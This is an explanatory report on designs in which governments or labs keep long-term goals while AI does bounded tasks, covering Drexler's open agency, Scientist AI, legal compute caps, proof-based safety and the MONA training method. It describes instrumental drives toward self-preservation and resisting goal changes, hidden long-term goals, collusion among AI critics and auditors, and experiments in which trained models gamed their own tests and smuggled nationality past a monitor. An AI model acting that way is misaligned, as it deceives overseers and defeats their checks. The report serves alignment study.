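# Human institutions that set long-term goals for bounded AI tools

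## What does it mean for people to hold the long-term goal while AI does bounded tasks?

Many worst-case accounts of advanced AI concern a system that pursues a far-reaching goal of its own for years. One proposed answer is for people to choose the long-term goal, break the work into tasks that each have an end, and decide which tasks to give to AI systems. These people usually belong to a government body, laboratory or company, which this report calls the *directing institution*.

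Suppose a national health agency has ten years to get its country ready for the next pandemic. Its leaders have decided what "ready" means, such as having a tested vaccine within six months of finding a new virus, and they review the plan every year. A staff member asks an AI system to draft a vaccine trial design by Friday, using a given set of published trial records and a fixed amount of computing time. On Friday the system delivers a protocol and the job ends. A statistician checks the sample size, a doctor checks the safety rules, and a committee decides whether to run the trial. The system can do this job without having any stake in how ready the country is in ten years.

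The trial design is a *bounded task*, meaning a piece of work with a stated output, a limit on time and resources, and an end. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a similar distinction between human jobs. Engineers and software developers make products that other people can judge on their merits, whereas the leaders of companies and countries set strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before they build it. People can likewise check the trial protocol before anyone uses it, whereas the real test of the ten-year readiness plan is the next pandemic.

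Barak and Edelman also argue that people with AI helpers of this kind could compete with an AI that plans for years. Drexler (2019) had already described advanced AI as a collection of services in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Both proposals try to have AI do the work without giving it a long-term goal.

### Why a long-term goal in the machine worries people

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument, which he called "instrumental convergence". Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones.

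The argument about survival assumes an agent with a goal that extends into the future. The agent has a reason to keep running, because it can then still act on the goal next year. It also has a reason to prevent changes to the goal, so that it will still be working toward it. Money, computing power and better technology let it do more in the meantime.

If the health agency's AI system acquired its own goal of ensuring that the country never suffers another pandemic, it would have reasons to avoid being replaced, to stop officials from rewriting its goal, and to gain laboratories, budget and influence over ministers, even if it had no malice. This is an *ambitious goal*, meaning one with a large scope and a long horizon, so that gaining resources and influence helps to achieve it. A system that aims only to produce a sound protocol by Friday would gain almost nothing from having influence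 over a minister eight years later.

Small goals are not automatically safe, though. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, then keep testing. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent continues as long as using more resources sacrifices nothing it values and no other action would serve its goal better. The equivalent in the health agency would be a system that takes over more and more computers to recheck one sample size. A bounded task therefore needs a limit on resources and a definite end as well as a modest aim.

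Bostrom reasoned about idealised agents far more capable than any person. We can learn the direction of a pressure from his argument, but little about how strongly it acts on a particular system.

### Three horizons

"Short-term AI" is ambiguous because at least three things about a system can be short. A *horizon* is how far ahead something reaches, and it matters a great deal what that something is.

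| Horizon | What it measures | In the health agency |
|---|---|---|
| Of the task | The time from the request to the finished work | Monday to Friday |
| Of training | How far ahead the consequences lie that affect the system's reward | Perhaps one evening, if graders scored each practice protocol the same day |
| Of the goal | How far ahead the outcomes lie that the system aims at, if it aims at any | Friday's draft, or possibly something years away |

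A staff member sets the time horizon of the AI's task, and the developer sets, or tries to set, the horizon used in training. Nobody directly sets the horizon of the AI's goal, and this causes most of the difficulty.

In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, the system learns a rule for choosing actions. The scoring gives training a horizon. If the score arrives only at the end of a chess game, the rule can include giving up the queen now for a win much later. Developers can also score every action separately and ignore what follows. A system is *myopic* if it chooses each action for its immediate evaluation, without regard to later rewards.

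Barak and Edelman illustrate the difference with an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a test and, once in use, also writes the tests for its own future code. It could write a faulty test, take a low score today, and then pass easily from then on. With invented numbers, a proper test might earn 1 point today and half a point on each of the next five tasks, for a total of 3.5. A faulty test might earn 0 today and a full point on each of the next five, for a total of 5. A system that maximises the total writes the faulty test, while a myopic system compares only today's scores and writes the proper one.

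Between these extremes, developers can multiply each later reward by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At 0 the system is myopic. With the numbers above, the faulty test brings the higher discounted reward once the factor passes about 0.71.

The three horizons can differ in length. Language models learn largely by predicting the next fragment of text, but people use them to write whole documents, so a task can be far longer than anything scored in training. A long task doesn't require a long-term goal either. The system drafting the protocol may plan its week, with a literature search on Tuesday and calculations on Wednesday, but every step serves the draft, and the system has nothing left to pursue once the draft is finished.

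The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines how a system trained on short tasks might still end up with a long-term goal. Suppose one version of the protocol-writing system aims only to produce a sound protocol tonight, while another aims at successful vaccine programmes, with no deadline, and writes a sound protocol tonight because that serves its goal. Both produce the same work and earn the same score in training, so the developer can't tell them apart by their scores.

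One reason Carlsmith gives for expecting AI systems to develop long-term goals is that goals plausibly have no time limit by default. But training penalises a long-term goal whenever it leads the system to give up reward now for a later benefit, and developers can look for situations that prompt that trade. He thinks long-term goals are more likely in systems trained on long projects, such as making money for a company over a year, and that much useful safety research may not need such training. These arguments are theoretical, and Carlsmith wants experiments to test them. Barak and Edelman are much more optimistic, but they concede in a footnote that training in short episodes could accidentally produce a long-term goal. They expect that to be an easier problem than giving the right goals to an AI that is meant to care about the long term.

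Even the time horizon of training can be hard to identify. Developers call a unit of training an "episode", but Carlsmith points out that the horizon depends on how far ahead consequences still influence the adjustments made to the system. He cites 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues in which very simple agents learned to optimise across episodes, although their learning method was myopic on paper. So if a developer says a system was "only trained on short tasks", somebody has to check that against the details of the training.

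### Tools, agents, oracles, genies and sovereigns

An older way to draw the line is by what the system does with its conclusions, rather than by time. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on AI risk. The idea of "tool AI" apparently dates to his 2011 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

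Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by criteria such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's intermediate effects and other actions that score well, while the agent carries out the action.

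For the health agency, a tool would list trial designs, ranked by how soon each would give a clear answer. An agent would register the trial and order the doses. If there were too little data, the tool would report what to collect and why, then stop. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate recommending an action from carrying it out in most or all modern software. A very capable AI in tool mode would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, since nothing in its instructions would give it a reason to mislead the reader.

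Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, divides AI systems more finely, into four types. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* acts autonomously in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. A *tool*, in Bostrom's definition, is a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. The agency could ask an oracle which trial design gives the earliest answer, tell a genie to book the test sites, or put a sovereign in charge of keeping the country ready.

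Bostrom thinks there is little difference between genies and sovereigns, and the example supports him. "Keep the country ready" is also a command, and a genie that accepted it would work on it for ten years. He adds that each type could more or less emulate the others. The labels describe ways of keeping control and don't limit what a system can do.

People disagree about whether a tool is a separate type of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) and classed the tool as a kind of oracle that makes plans and does not modify itself. According to the companion guide, *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, his objection is essentially that it doesn't seem easy to formally specify a tool AI that could do no catastrophic harm.

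The same guide makes a distinction that partly provides such a specification. A program can search for a plan that would succeed if people followed it, or it can search for the words that would bring about the best result once people had read them. Both programs only print text, but persuasive wording doesn't raise a plan's score in the first search, whereas a misleading report can score highest in the second. The first program may still suggest a plan with a flaw that nobody notices, but it did not choose the plan for hiding the flaw.

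For this division of labour, it is useful to define *tool AI* fairly broadly, as AI that supplies answers, plans or finished work on request and does not pursue aims of its own. Short-horizon AI is a wider class. Barak and Edelman stress that it includes systems that drive cars and execute trades. They count maximising next week's return on shares as a short-term goal, and raising a company's market value over the next decade as a long-term one. A system can therefore act in the world, and do damage, with no plans beyond the week. The health agency's genie, for example, could book the wrong sites or leak patients' records within days.

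Agency in current systems comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide it into seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations about actions, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A system can be strong in some of these and weak in others. They note that today's AI agents rate fairly high on several, but that for now people mostly specify the goals, while the systems are free to set sub-goals and carry out plans. This is close to the arrangement in the health agency. But Chai and Railton are describing current practice, and they observe that nothing in the general idea of agency requires the goals to come from outside.

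### Three questions about the arrangement

Even if the health agency's arrangement works as intended, the agency and its AI tools may together form an agent. Chai and Railton remark in a footnote that a group made up of agents can also be capable of agency in its own right. The health agency has a ten-year goal, and a bigger budget and more influence would help it reach that goal. Bostrom never mentions what the agent is made of in his argument about resources. Keeping the ambitious goal out of the software may therefore just move it to an organization that has become much more capable.

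People may also lose control of the long-term goal. Somebody has to write the tasks and read the drafts, and the less the AI directs itself, the more of this work people have to do. *Superintelligence 16* warns that if people are slow and scarce compared with AI, there may be strong pressure to automate all decision-making. The agency might begin by letting a system choose next week's tasks and find after a few years that nobody on the staff can explain the reasons for its plan.

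Someone also has to be able to check the directing institution. *Superintelligence 15*, in its summary of Bostrom, includes the point that an oracle can be misused even when it works as intended. The agency's leaders could have humans make every long-term decision and still use the outbreak-tracking system to follow political opponents, through bounded tasks that each end on Friday. To detect and stop this, a parliament, court or auditor would need to know which tasks the agency had ordered, who authorized them and for what purpose, and have the power to stop the next one.

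## Which proposals give governments or labs the long view, and how would they work?

Several researchers have proposed designs in which people hold the long-term goal, but their main safeguards differ. The engineer Eric Drexler relies on how an organization divides up its work, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues rely on how the AI learns. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants legal limits on what developers may build, and the researcher David Dalrymple wants mathematical proof before an AI system acts. Each design must specify who holds the goal, what limits the AI and who approves its actions.

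### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler's 2019 report describes AI by the services it performs, with translation as the standard example. The system takes in a text, produces a translation, and is done. To translate well, it may need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, perhaps more than any person knows, but that knowledge gives it no reason to plan anything. If developers train the system for efficiency as well as quality, training penalizes any computation it spends on something other than the translation.

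The services become "comprehensive" because they include the service of developing new services. Drexler argues that AI research consists of tasks that people now do, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too. The improvement then happens across many separate systems, as it does in an industry. For example, a system can build a better translator without changing itself or making the translator able to build anything. Many older accounts of advanced AI instead feature a single machine that rewrites itself until it outstrips everyone.

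Larger jobs work the same way. For an engineering design, one component develops a rough concept in conversation with the customer, and another turns it into a technical specification. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification, and a shared library keeps the useful results for reuse. Drexler notes that human engineers already organize their work like this.

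The customers set the goal, and for the largest decisions they are governments and company leaders. Drexler expects these leaders to keep control of it, because an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one on instinct. He accepts that missile defence and high-speed trading favour direct AI control, because a slow decision loses. But a fast reaction doesn't require a machine to write the strategy. Officials have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, and it still provides for an immediate response to an attack.

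People also approve the important actions, but Drexler would have them oversee some work more closely than other work. In medical research, he wants strong human oversight of spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, where laws and institutions often require it already. He thinks basic AI research, such as the search for better algorithms and training methods, could proceed quickly with relatively little human guidance, because its products have no effect on the world until someone builds an application from them. This requires a lot of trust, because a flaw in a basic training method could reach every service built with it, and the people checking each service would have to find it from the outside. Drexler answers that stable products made for a stated purpose are well suited to long testing before anyone uses them.

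The scheme works only if developers can tell when a system is doing something besides its task. A protocol-writing system with a hidden long-term goal, the case Carlsmith's argument raises, would pass any test of the protocol alone. Drexler himself lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour among the topics that need further study.

People must also refrain from using the services to build an ambitious agent. A collection of services that can build anything can build one, and Drexler counts this among the risks, along with use by criminals and hostile states. He thinks people would have little temptation to build such an agent, since it would offer little that the services don't already provide. He is less reassuring about advice, because if developers compete on how much customers want their systems' output, they have an incentive to supply advice that is appealing but harmful,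 much as publishers can profit from false news.

### The open agency model

In 2023 Drexler described more precisely how an institution might use such services for a large project that needs many skills over a long time, such as building a factory. He called the arrangement an "open agency". Suppose the health agency from the earlier example wants a vaccine factory.

The agency's leaders begin by setting a goal of 50 million doses within six months of finding a new virus. They set limits of £600 million and four years, and they rule out any site near housing.

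Generative models, which produce text or designs on request, then draft plans. One plan is for a single large plant, another converts two old breweries, and a third spreads production over small units that fit on trucks. The agency asks for many plans and discards most of them. It states the goal in its request, so if the leaders change their minds, they write a new request. Drexler contrasts this with an agent that has a goal of its own and may resist attempts to change it.

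Other models criticise the drafts. One recalculates the costs, another looks for ways the virus could escape, and another works out what happens if the only supplier of air filters goes bankrupt. The leaders read the surviving plans and the criticisms, with AI advisers to explain the trade-offs, and choose the breweries.

The work is now divided into bounded tasks for separate agents. One has three weeks and £4 million to order steel tanks. Another has ten days to write the ventilation software. While they work, auditing systems report spending, delays and faults to the leaders, who can change the plan or the goal itself. If a new type of vaccine that needs only a tenth of the space arrives in the second year, the agency may no longer want the second brewery.

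Drexler stresses that this model divides roles but doesn't limit how competent each system is. The agent ordering the tanks might be able to design the whole factory, and copies of one very large model could fill every role. The agency therefore relies on controlling what each system receives, what it may do and who reads the result, rather than on the systems being weak.

But if the planner, the critic and the auditor can all be copies of one model, they might collude to hide one another's faults. Drexler addresses this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent essay that draws together two years of his articles. He argues that collusion requires several systems to cooperate toward a shared improper goal, while the agency gives them opposing jobs. Rival planners compete to produce better plans and sharper criticisms. The agency can also train its systems differently and restrict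 what they can send to one another. With these measures, the result can be trustworthy even if some of the systems aren't.

This guards against conspiracy better than it guards against shared mistakes. Two critics trained on the same engineering textbooks can miss the same fault in the ventilation without ever communicating. An agency that uses one model for every role has to add variety deliberately, through different training, different evidence or human specialists.

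*Framework for a Hypercapable World* also gives Drexler's current reason for expecting AI to accept such roles. Evolution gave all living things a drive to survive because animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Developers, by contrast, select AI models for how well they do tasks, and a model's survival isn't part of the training objective. Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence is a real danger in systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but he denies that high capability requires such a goal. He still considers hidden misaligned goals, reward gaming and human misuse real risks, and he regards them as engineering and governance problems.

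Drexler's prediction that AI will break bottlenecks partly by bypassing inflexible organizations fits poorly with the rest of the essay. The open agency model needs leaders with the time and skill to choose, and with enough authority that others can't go around them. But a health agency that takes six weeks to compare factory plans could look inflexible to a company that wants to sell it a finished factory.

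### How much does choosing a plan steer it?

An early critic of the open agency model doubted that choosing among proposals gives people much control. The argument measures the information in a choice in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of two equally likely plans conveys 1 bit, one of four conveys 2, and one of eight conveys 3. In general, a choice among N equally likely plans conveys log₂ N bits.

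The critic supposed, very generously, that people could read four billion proposals and pick the best. That choice conveys about 32 bits. A plan for an advanced task takes up at least kilobytes, and even a one-kilobyte plan contains about 8,000 bits, so the choice would settle less than half a percent of its information. The critic suggested using feedback instead of selection. If people compared the same four billion proposals in pairs, and the system used each judgment to improve the next pair, they would supply two billion bits.

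The arithmetic is correct, but people don't need to supply every bit in a plan. A competent planning model can work out the thickness of a pipe, for example, from the pressure inside it. Drexler also expects developers to train models on the enormous written record of human opinions to predict what people will approve of, and such models could fill in many ordinary preferences. The leaders' first instructions also supply information. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a page of requirements might carry 2,000 bits, far more than the three bits in the final choice among eight plans.

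Two billion comparisons are also impractical, since at one minute each they would take a person about 3,800 years without sleep. Written criticism is more practical feedback. A 100-word note explaining why the breweries are too close to a river carries perhaps 500 bits, and an official can write it in ten minutes.

The objection does succeed against the idea that a leader can steer just by choosing from a menu. If the planning model is biased toward large, prestigious buildings, all eight plans may include one, in which case no choice among them will produce a small factory. Somebody has to notice what is missing and ask for it. Drexler's model allows for this because it includes criticism and revision, but people then steer mostly through instructions and repeated corrections, which is far more work than choosing a plan. If developers also use the corrections to train the planner, the results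 depend heavily on how they reward it, which is the problem that the training method MONA addresses.

### Could one agent have the same limits?

Drexler contrasts agents with open-ended goals, which may secretly plan to gain power, with agencies whose tasks are bounded in time and money. In another objection, a critic called this comparison unfair because a developer could also give a single agent a deadline and a budget.

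The size of the task matters more here than whether someone has put a limit on it. The health agency could tell one AI agent to build the factory within four years for £600 million, and that would count as a bounded task. But four years is long enough for the agent to benefit from gaining influence and a larger budget. In the open agency version, the agent that orders tanks has only three weeks.

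The agency could also split the single agent's work into a series of three-week jobs. Someone else would then have to plan the series and check the results. This would be Drexler's arrangement with only one model, which his distinction between roles and competence allows.

Other designs can have time and budget limits too. The open agency model's advantage is that different systems propose, approve and report. A single agent that overspends on tanks and also writes the progress report could hide the overspending. An auditor would need its own access to the bank records to find it, not just the agent's report. Drexler points out that an open agency has to write its plans down so that the next system can carry them out, but a readable plan can similarly mislead, and the critic wanted researchers to examine what happened inside the model while it produced the plan.

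Drexler accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving a car or playing a board game. But he says that merging a factory's planning, decisions, work and auditing into one opaque process would be expensive and only appear simpler. His evidence is how people already run big projects, including the Moon landings. These projects show that dividing labour can achieve very difficult things, but not how the costs would compare once one AI system can do all the jobs. They also don't rule out sound parts adding up to a dangerous whole, as sometimes happens in companies.

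### Scientist AI

Drexler hopes that training on tasks will give AI systems no aims of their own. Bengio, who founded the nonprofit LawZero, wants a training method that makes this much more likely. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed one called *Scientist AI*. Its central part is a Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The health agency could ask it for the probability that a certain air filter will fail within five years.

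*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that such a system would be safe. The paper traces many of the dangers of current AI to goals that nobody specified. A language model that learns to continue human writing may also pick up human drives, including self-preservation. Later training rewards answers that people like, which pushes the model to influence its readers.

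Their remedy begins with the training data. Suppose a manufacturer claims in a brochure that a filter stops 99.9% of virus particles. The developers record that the manufacturer made this claim, with the date and source, and treat its truth as a separate unknown. They can enter measurements and mathematical proofs as facts. To explain the data, the Predictor then has to estimate whether the filter works, not just learn how manufacturers talk. It should weigh all the plausible explanations by how well they fit the evidence, an ideal statisticians call the *Bayesian posterior*. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as "the laboratory tested the filter when it was dry", and the Predictor judges their probability as well.

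The next requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, in which developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. If the agency buys the filter and the filter fails, developers can add that outcome to a larger dataset for a later training run, but they may not use it to adjust the current Predictor or to choose between saved versions. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not reward it for favoring one effect over another.

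Bengio and colleagues illustrate the requirement with a point that moves left or right along a line, in a direction that depends partly on the published prediction. A system aiming to move the point to +5 could publish predictions that push it right when it is below 5 and left when it is above. Under their condition, any pull toward +5 on one side must come with an equal pull toward −5 on the other, so the system can't steer the point to +5 from everywhere. They acknowledge that the condition still allows a pull toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

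To put the Predictor to use, someone must add a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that sends it questions and uses the answers. The scaffold contains any agency the system needs, under explicit criteria that auditors can check. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, a guardrail in the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much this would raise the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, compared with doing nothing. The guardrail measures the rise in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. A rise from 1% to 2% is about 0.70, while a rise from 40% to 41% is only about 0.04. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first and allow the second. Because many small rises can add up, Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole series of answers.

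Their main theorem limits the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would push the risk of harm past that overall limit despite the guardrail. They argue that this chance is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among the random starting points of training, at any given level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. As an invented example, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such Predictors a thousand times more common, the chance is at most one in a million.

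Bengio and colleagues expect the first number to be tiny, because serious harm would require many false "this is safe" answers that all fit together. They expect the second to be small because training never rewards the harm. Both expectations are plausible, but they are based on argument, not measurements of a trained system. The method for sorting data into claims and facts is still a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that developers will find it hard to check consequence-invariance from a system's behaviour alone.

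People hold the long-term goal in this design mostly because the Predictor has none. The designers decide what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question that they don't resolve. The theorem doesn't cover who should give the system its work or for what purpose, nor does it cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. Such an agent wouldn't be hard to build. A program could query the Predictor for the action that would best serve a ten-year goal, carry it out and repeat.

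The guardrail also depends on inaction being the cautious choice. This is true for a factory plan, which can wait, but not for a ventilation system during a leak, so the designers of such a system have to specify a safe default action in advance.

Scientist AI therefore fits best as part of a larger arrangement. It could serve as the critic in Drexler's open agency, or as the check that each bounded agent must pass before it acts. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. A supervising Predictor can forecast the consequences, while independent verification and operational controls cover the rest of the system.

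### Limits in law and limits by proof

Even if one laboratory follows Drexler or Bengio, another may be careless. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, starts from that problem in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He regards AI as most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of these can still be extremely useful. For instance, a protein-folding program is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot that covers many subjects can leave every action to its user.

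Aguirre wants governments to stop developers from building systems that combine all three at a high level. Governments would mainly do this by legally capping the computing power used to train and run a model, and by imposing strict liability on developers who come close to the limit. Governments, answering to their citizens, would decide how far AI development may go, and people would direct the tools that are still allowed.

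The health agency could build its factory under these rules much as Drexler describes, but neither it nor a rival could lawfully replace the whole arrangement with one autonomous system. This works only if the major powers agree on the caps and can enforce them, and if computing power remains a reasonable measure of danger. If better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, a fixed cap permits a more capable system every year, so somebody has to keep lowering it.

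Dalrymple, known online as davidad, published his *open agency architecture* in 2022. It shares a name with Drexler's model but relies much more on mathematics. People and AI systems first build a formal model of the relevant part of the world. The people affected then negotiate a specification that says which outcomes are unacceptable and how unlikely they must be. An AI system that nobody needs to trust searches for a way to do the job and supplies a proof that its solution meets the specification. A much simpler program checks the proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director.

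In the factory, the formal model might cover air pressure, filters, doors and the staff who pass through them. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that live virus gets out. An AI system would write the ventilation software and a proof that it meets the specification, and the agency would install the software only if the checker accepted the proof. The AI could be far cleverer than the staff, because they would need to understand the specification and trust the checker, but not follow how the AI found the software or the proof.

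In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler makes the related prediction that AI will produce more and more code together with proofs. The method suits software because a program's behaviour follows from its text. It is harder to apply to a factory, where a worker might prop a door open with a chair. If the formal model contains no chairs, the virus can escape even though the proof is valid. The method therefore needs a model that covers everything important and a specification that expresses what people want. Both are easier to imagine for a ventilation system than for a country's ten-year readiness plan, so the long-term goal would stay with people partly because nobody could write it down precisely enough to prove anything about it.

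The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | Who holds the long-term goal | What bounds the AI | Who approves action | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Customers, including senior leaders in government and business | Narrow services, trained for quality and efficiency | People, for strategy and high-stakes applications; AI may control fast tactical responses | Developers can detect off-task behaviour, and few people want ambitious agents |
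| Open agency model | Leaders who set goals and budgets and can revise them | Separate roles and small tasks with limits on time and money | Leaders, after AI critics have examined the plans | Critics and auditors are independent, and leaders have time to correct plans as well as choose them |
| Scientist AI | People outside the Predictor; designers define the harms to avoid | Training that ignores the consequences of using the answers | A guardrail in the scaffold, under criteria that people set and audit | Dangerous Predictors are rare, training doesn't favour them, and doing nothing is safe |
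| *Keep the Future Human* | Governments and citizens | Legal caps on computing power, and a ban on combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Regulators for building systems; users for each use | Major powers agree and enforce the caps, and computing power tracks danger |
| Dalrymple's open agency architecture | The people who negotiate the specification | A formal specification and a proof that the AI's solution meets it | A proof checker first, then the people who decide to use the solution | The formal model includes what matters, and the specification says what people want |

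## How can a short-sighted AI be trained to serve a long-term plan?

A tool in any of these designs has to do things today that only become valuable later. For example, the health agency's protocol-writing system should record why it chose each dose, because another team will need the reasons in two years. Rewarding the system for what happens in two years teaches it to plan that far ahead, but if developers reward it only for how tonight's draft scores, it may leave the reasons out.

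The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in 2014. His *approval-directed agents* choose the action that their overseer would approve of most, instead of working out which action leads to the best result. The overseer can approve of recording the reasons because she knows who will need them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. They called it *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system maximises only its immediate score, but an overseer who thinks ahead helps to set that score.

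### Hacks that take several steps

MONA targets *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Some hacks take one step, such as giving a user a flattering answer that she will rate above a true one. A multi-step hack takes two or more steps that raise the score only when combined. For example, Barak and Edelman's AI programmer writes a faulty test today so that its code passes easily later.

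Developers usually deal with a hack by changing the scoring once they notice it, which doesn't work if nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts can understand to the area under a spotlight. Much oversight research aims to widen the spotlight so that people can judge more of what a system does, while MONA aims to keep the system to strategies that experts can already understand.

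Developers can score a system by what happened after it acted (*outcome-based feedback*) or by whether its steps and reasons look sound, without using the results (*process-based feedback*). Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 had already studied scores for individual steps. But scoring each step separately isn't enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores, so an early step gets credit for high scores that come later. A system can then learn steps that look sound and also set up an undeserved reward. Developers therefore have to decide how far back the credit goes as well as where each score comes from, and MONA restricts both.

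### The two objectives

At step i of a task, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that gives the largest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … ]

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, and r(sᵢ, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in that situation. The terms rᵢ₊₁, rᵢ₊₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, up to the end of the task. The discount factor γ shrinks each reward according to its delay. E is the expected value, the average over the ways events could unfold, given how the system will behave from then on.

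MONA favours the action that gives the largest value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

The first term, rᴵ, is again the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula includes no rewards from later steps, so the future counts only through this estimate. In practice, one grader can give a single score that covers both terms.

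Suppose the protocol-writing system has one evening and two options. Option A is to polish the current draft, which is worth 5 now and nothing later. Option B is to sort the agency's old trial records, which is worth 1 now and 10 later because it makes every later draft easier. The overseer gives Option A no approval because it won't help with later work. These figures leave out discounting.

| Training | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
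|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 5 | 1 + 10 = 11 | B |
| Immediate reward only | 5 | 1 | A |
| MONA, approval of 8 for B | 5 | 1 + 8 = 9 | B |
| MONA, approval of 3 for B | 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | A |

In the last row, the overseer has misjudged the records, and the agency loses a benefit that ordinary training would have found. But she doesn't need to be exact, because any approval above 4 leads to the right choice.

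Now suppose the system gets the later 10 in option B by quietly altering the checklist that graders will use on its future drafts, which nobody wants it to do. Ordinary training still favours B by 11 to 5, because the numbers are the same. An overseer who sees no good reason to change the checklist gives no approval, so B loses by 1 to 5. This works even if she doesn't recognise the trick, as long as she withholds credit for a benefit she can't see.

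Farquhar and colleagues also prove two results about MONA's performance. If approval always equals what the best possible continuation would earn, the short-sighted choices are also the best long-run choices. If approval equals what an expert would earn by taking over after the action, the system does at least as well as that expert and can do better. So if the overseer's foresight is very accurate, the two together choose as a long-range planner would, even though the system compares only immediate scores.

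### What the system has a reason to influence

The main theorem in *MONA* concerns *control incentives*. A system has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, these incentives cover every situation and reward from the current step to the end of the task. Under MONA, they cover only the current situation, reward and approval.

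The proof uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. The AI has an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for that action. Under MONA, rewards from later steps don't count, so no such path runs through a later step.

In the health agency, the protocol-writing system would have a reason to make tonight's draft look good to the statistician who approves it, even by misleading her, but no reason to arrange for a more lenient statistician next month. The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, which may differ from what the trained system learns to pursue.

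### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings where a multi-step hack could earn more reward. Two of the settings had two steps and used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether a reward at the second step could change what the model learned to do at the first.

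In the coding setting, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. A language model scored the tests on whether each was valid and correct, but not on whether together they covered the problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed, so the model could raise its score by writing correct tests that were far too easy.

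The researchers ran each method with ten *seeds*, or repeats with different random choices. Ordinary training produced high scores and easy tests, but the programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA earned lower scores in training but did better on the thorough tests. Models tried the easy-test strategy under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it. Because Gemini already solved such problems well, the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what it explored and learned.

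The loan setting tested whether a model would get information past a monitor. The model first rewrote an invented loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The monitor, a second copy of Gemini that did not change during training, penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it 100% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model relying on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A higher average meant that the rewritten text still conveyed nationality.

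Over five seeds, ordinary training pushed the model's score above the highest level possible without using nationality, while the model almost never triggered the penalty. Its rewritten texts encoded the applicant's nationality indirectly. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored at about the highest level possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

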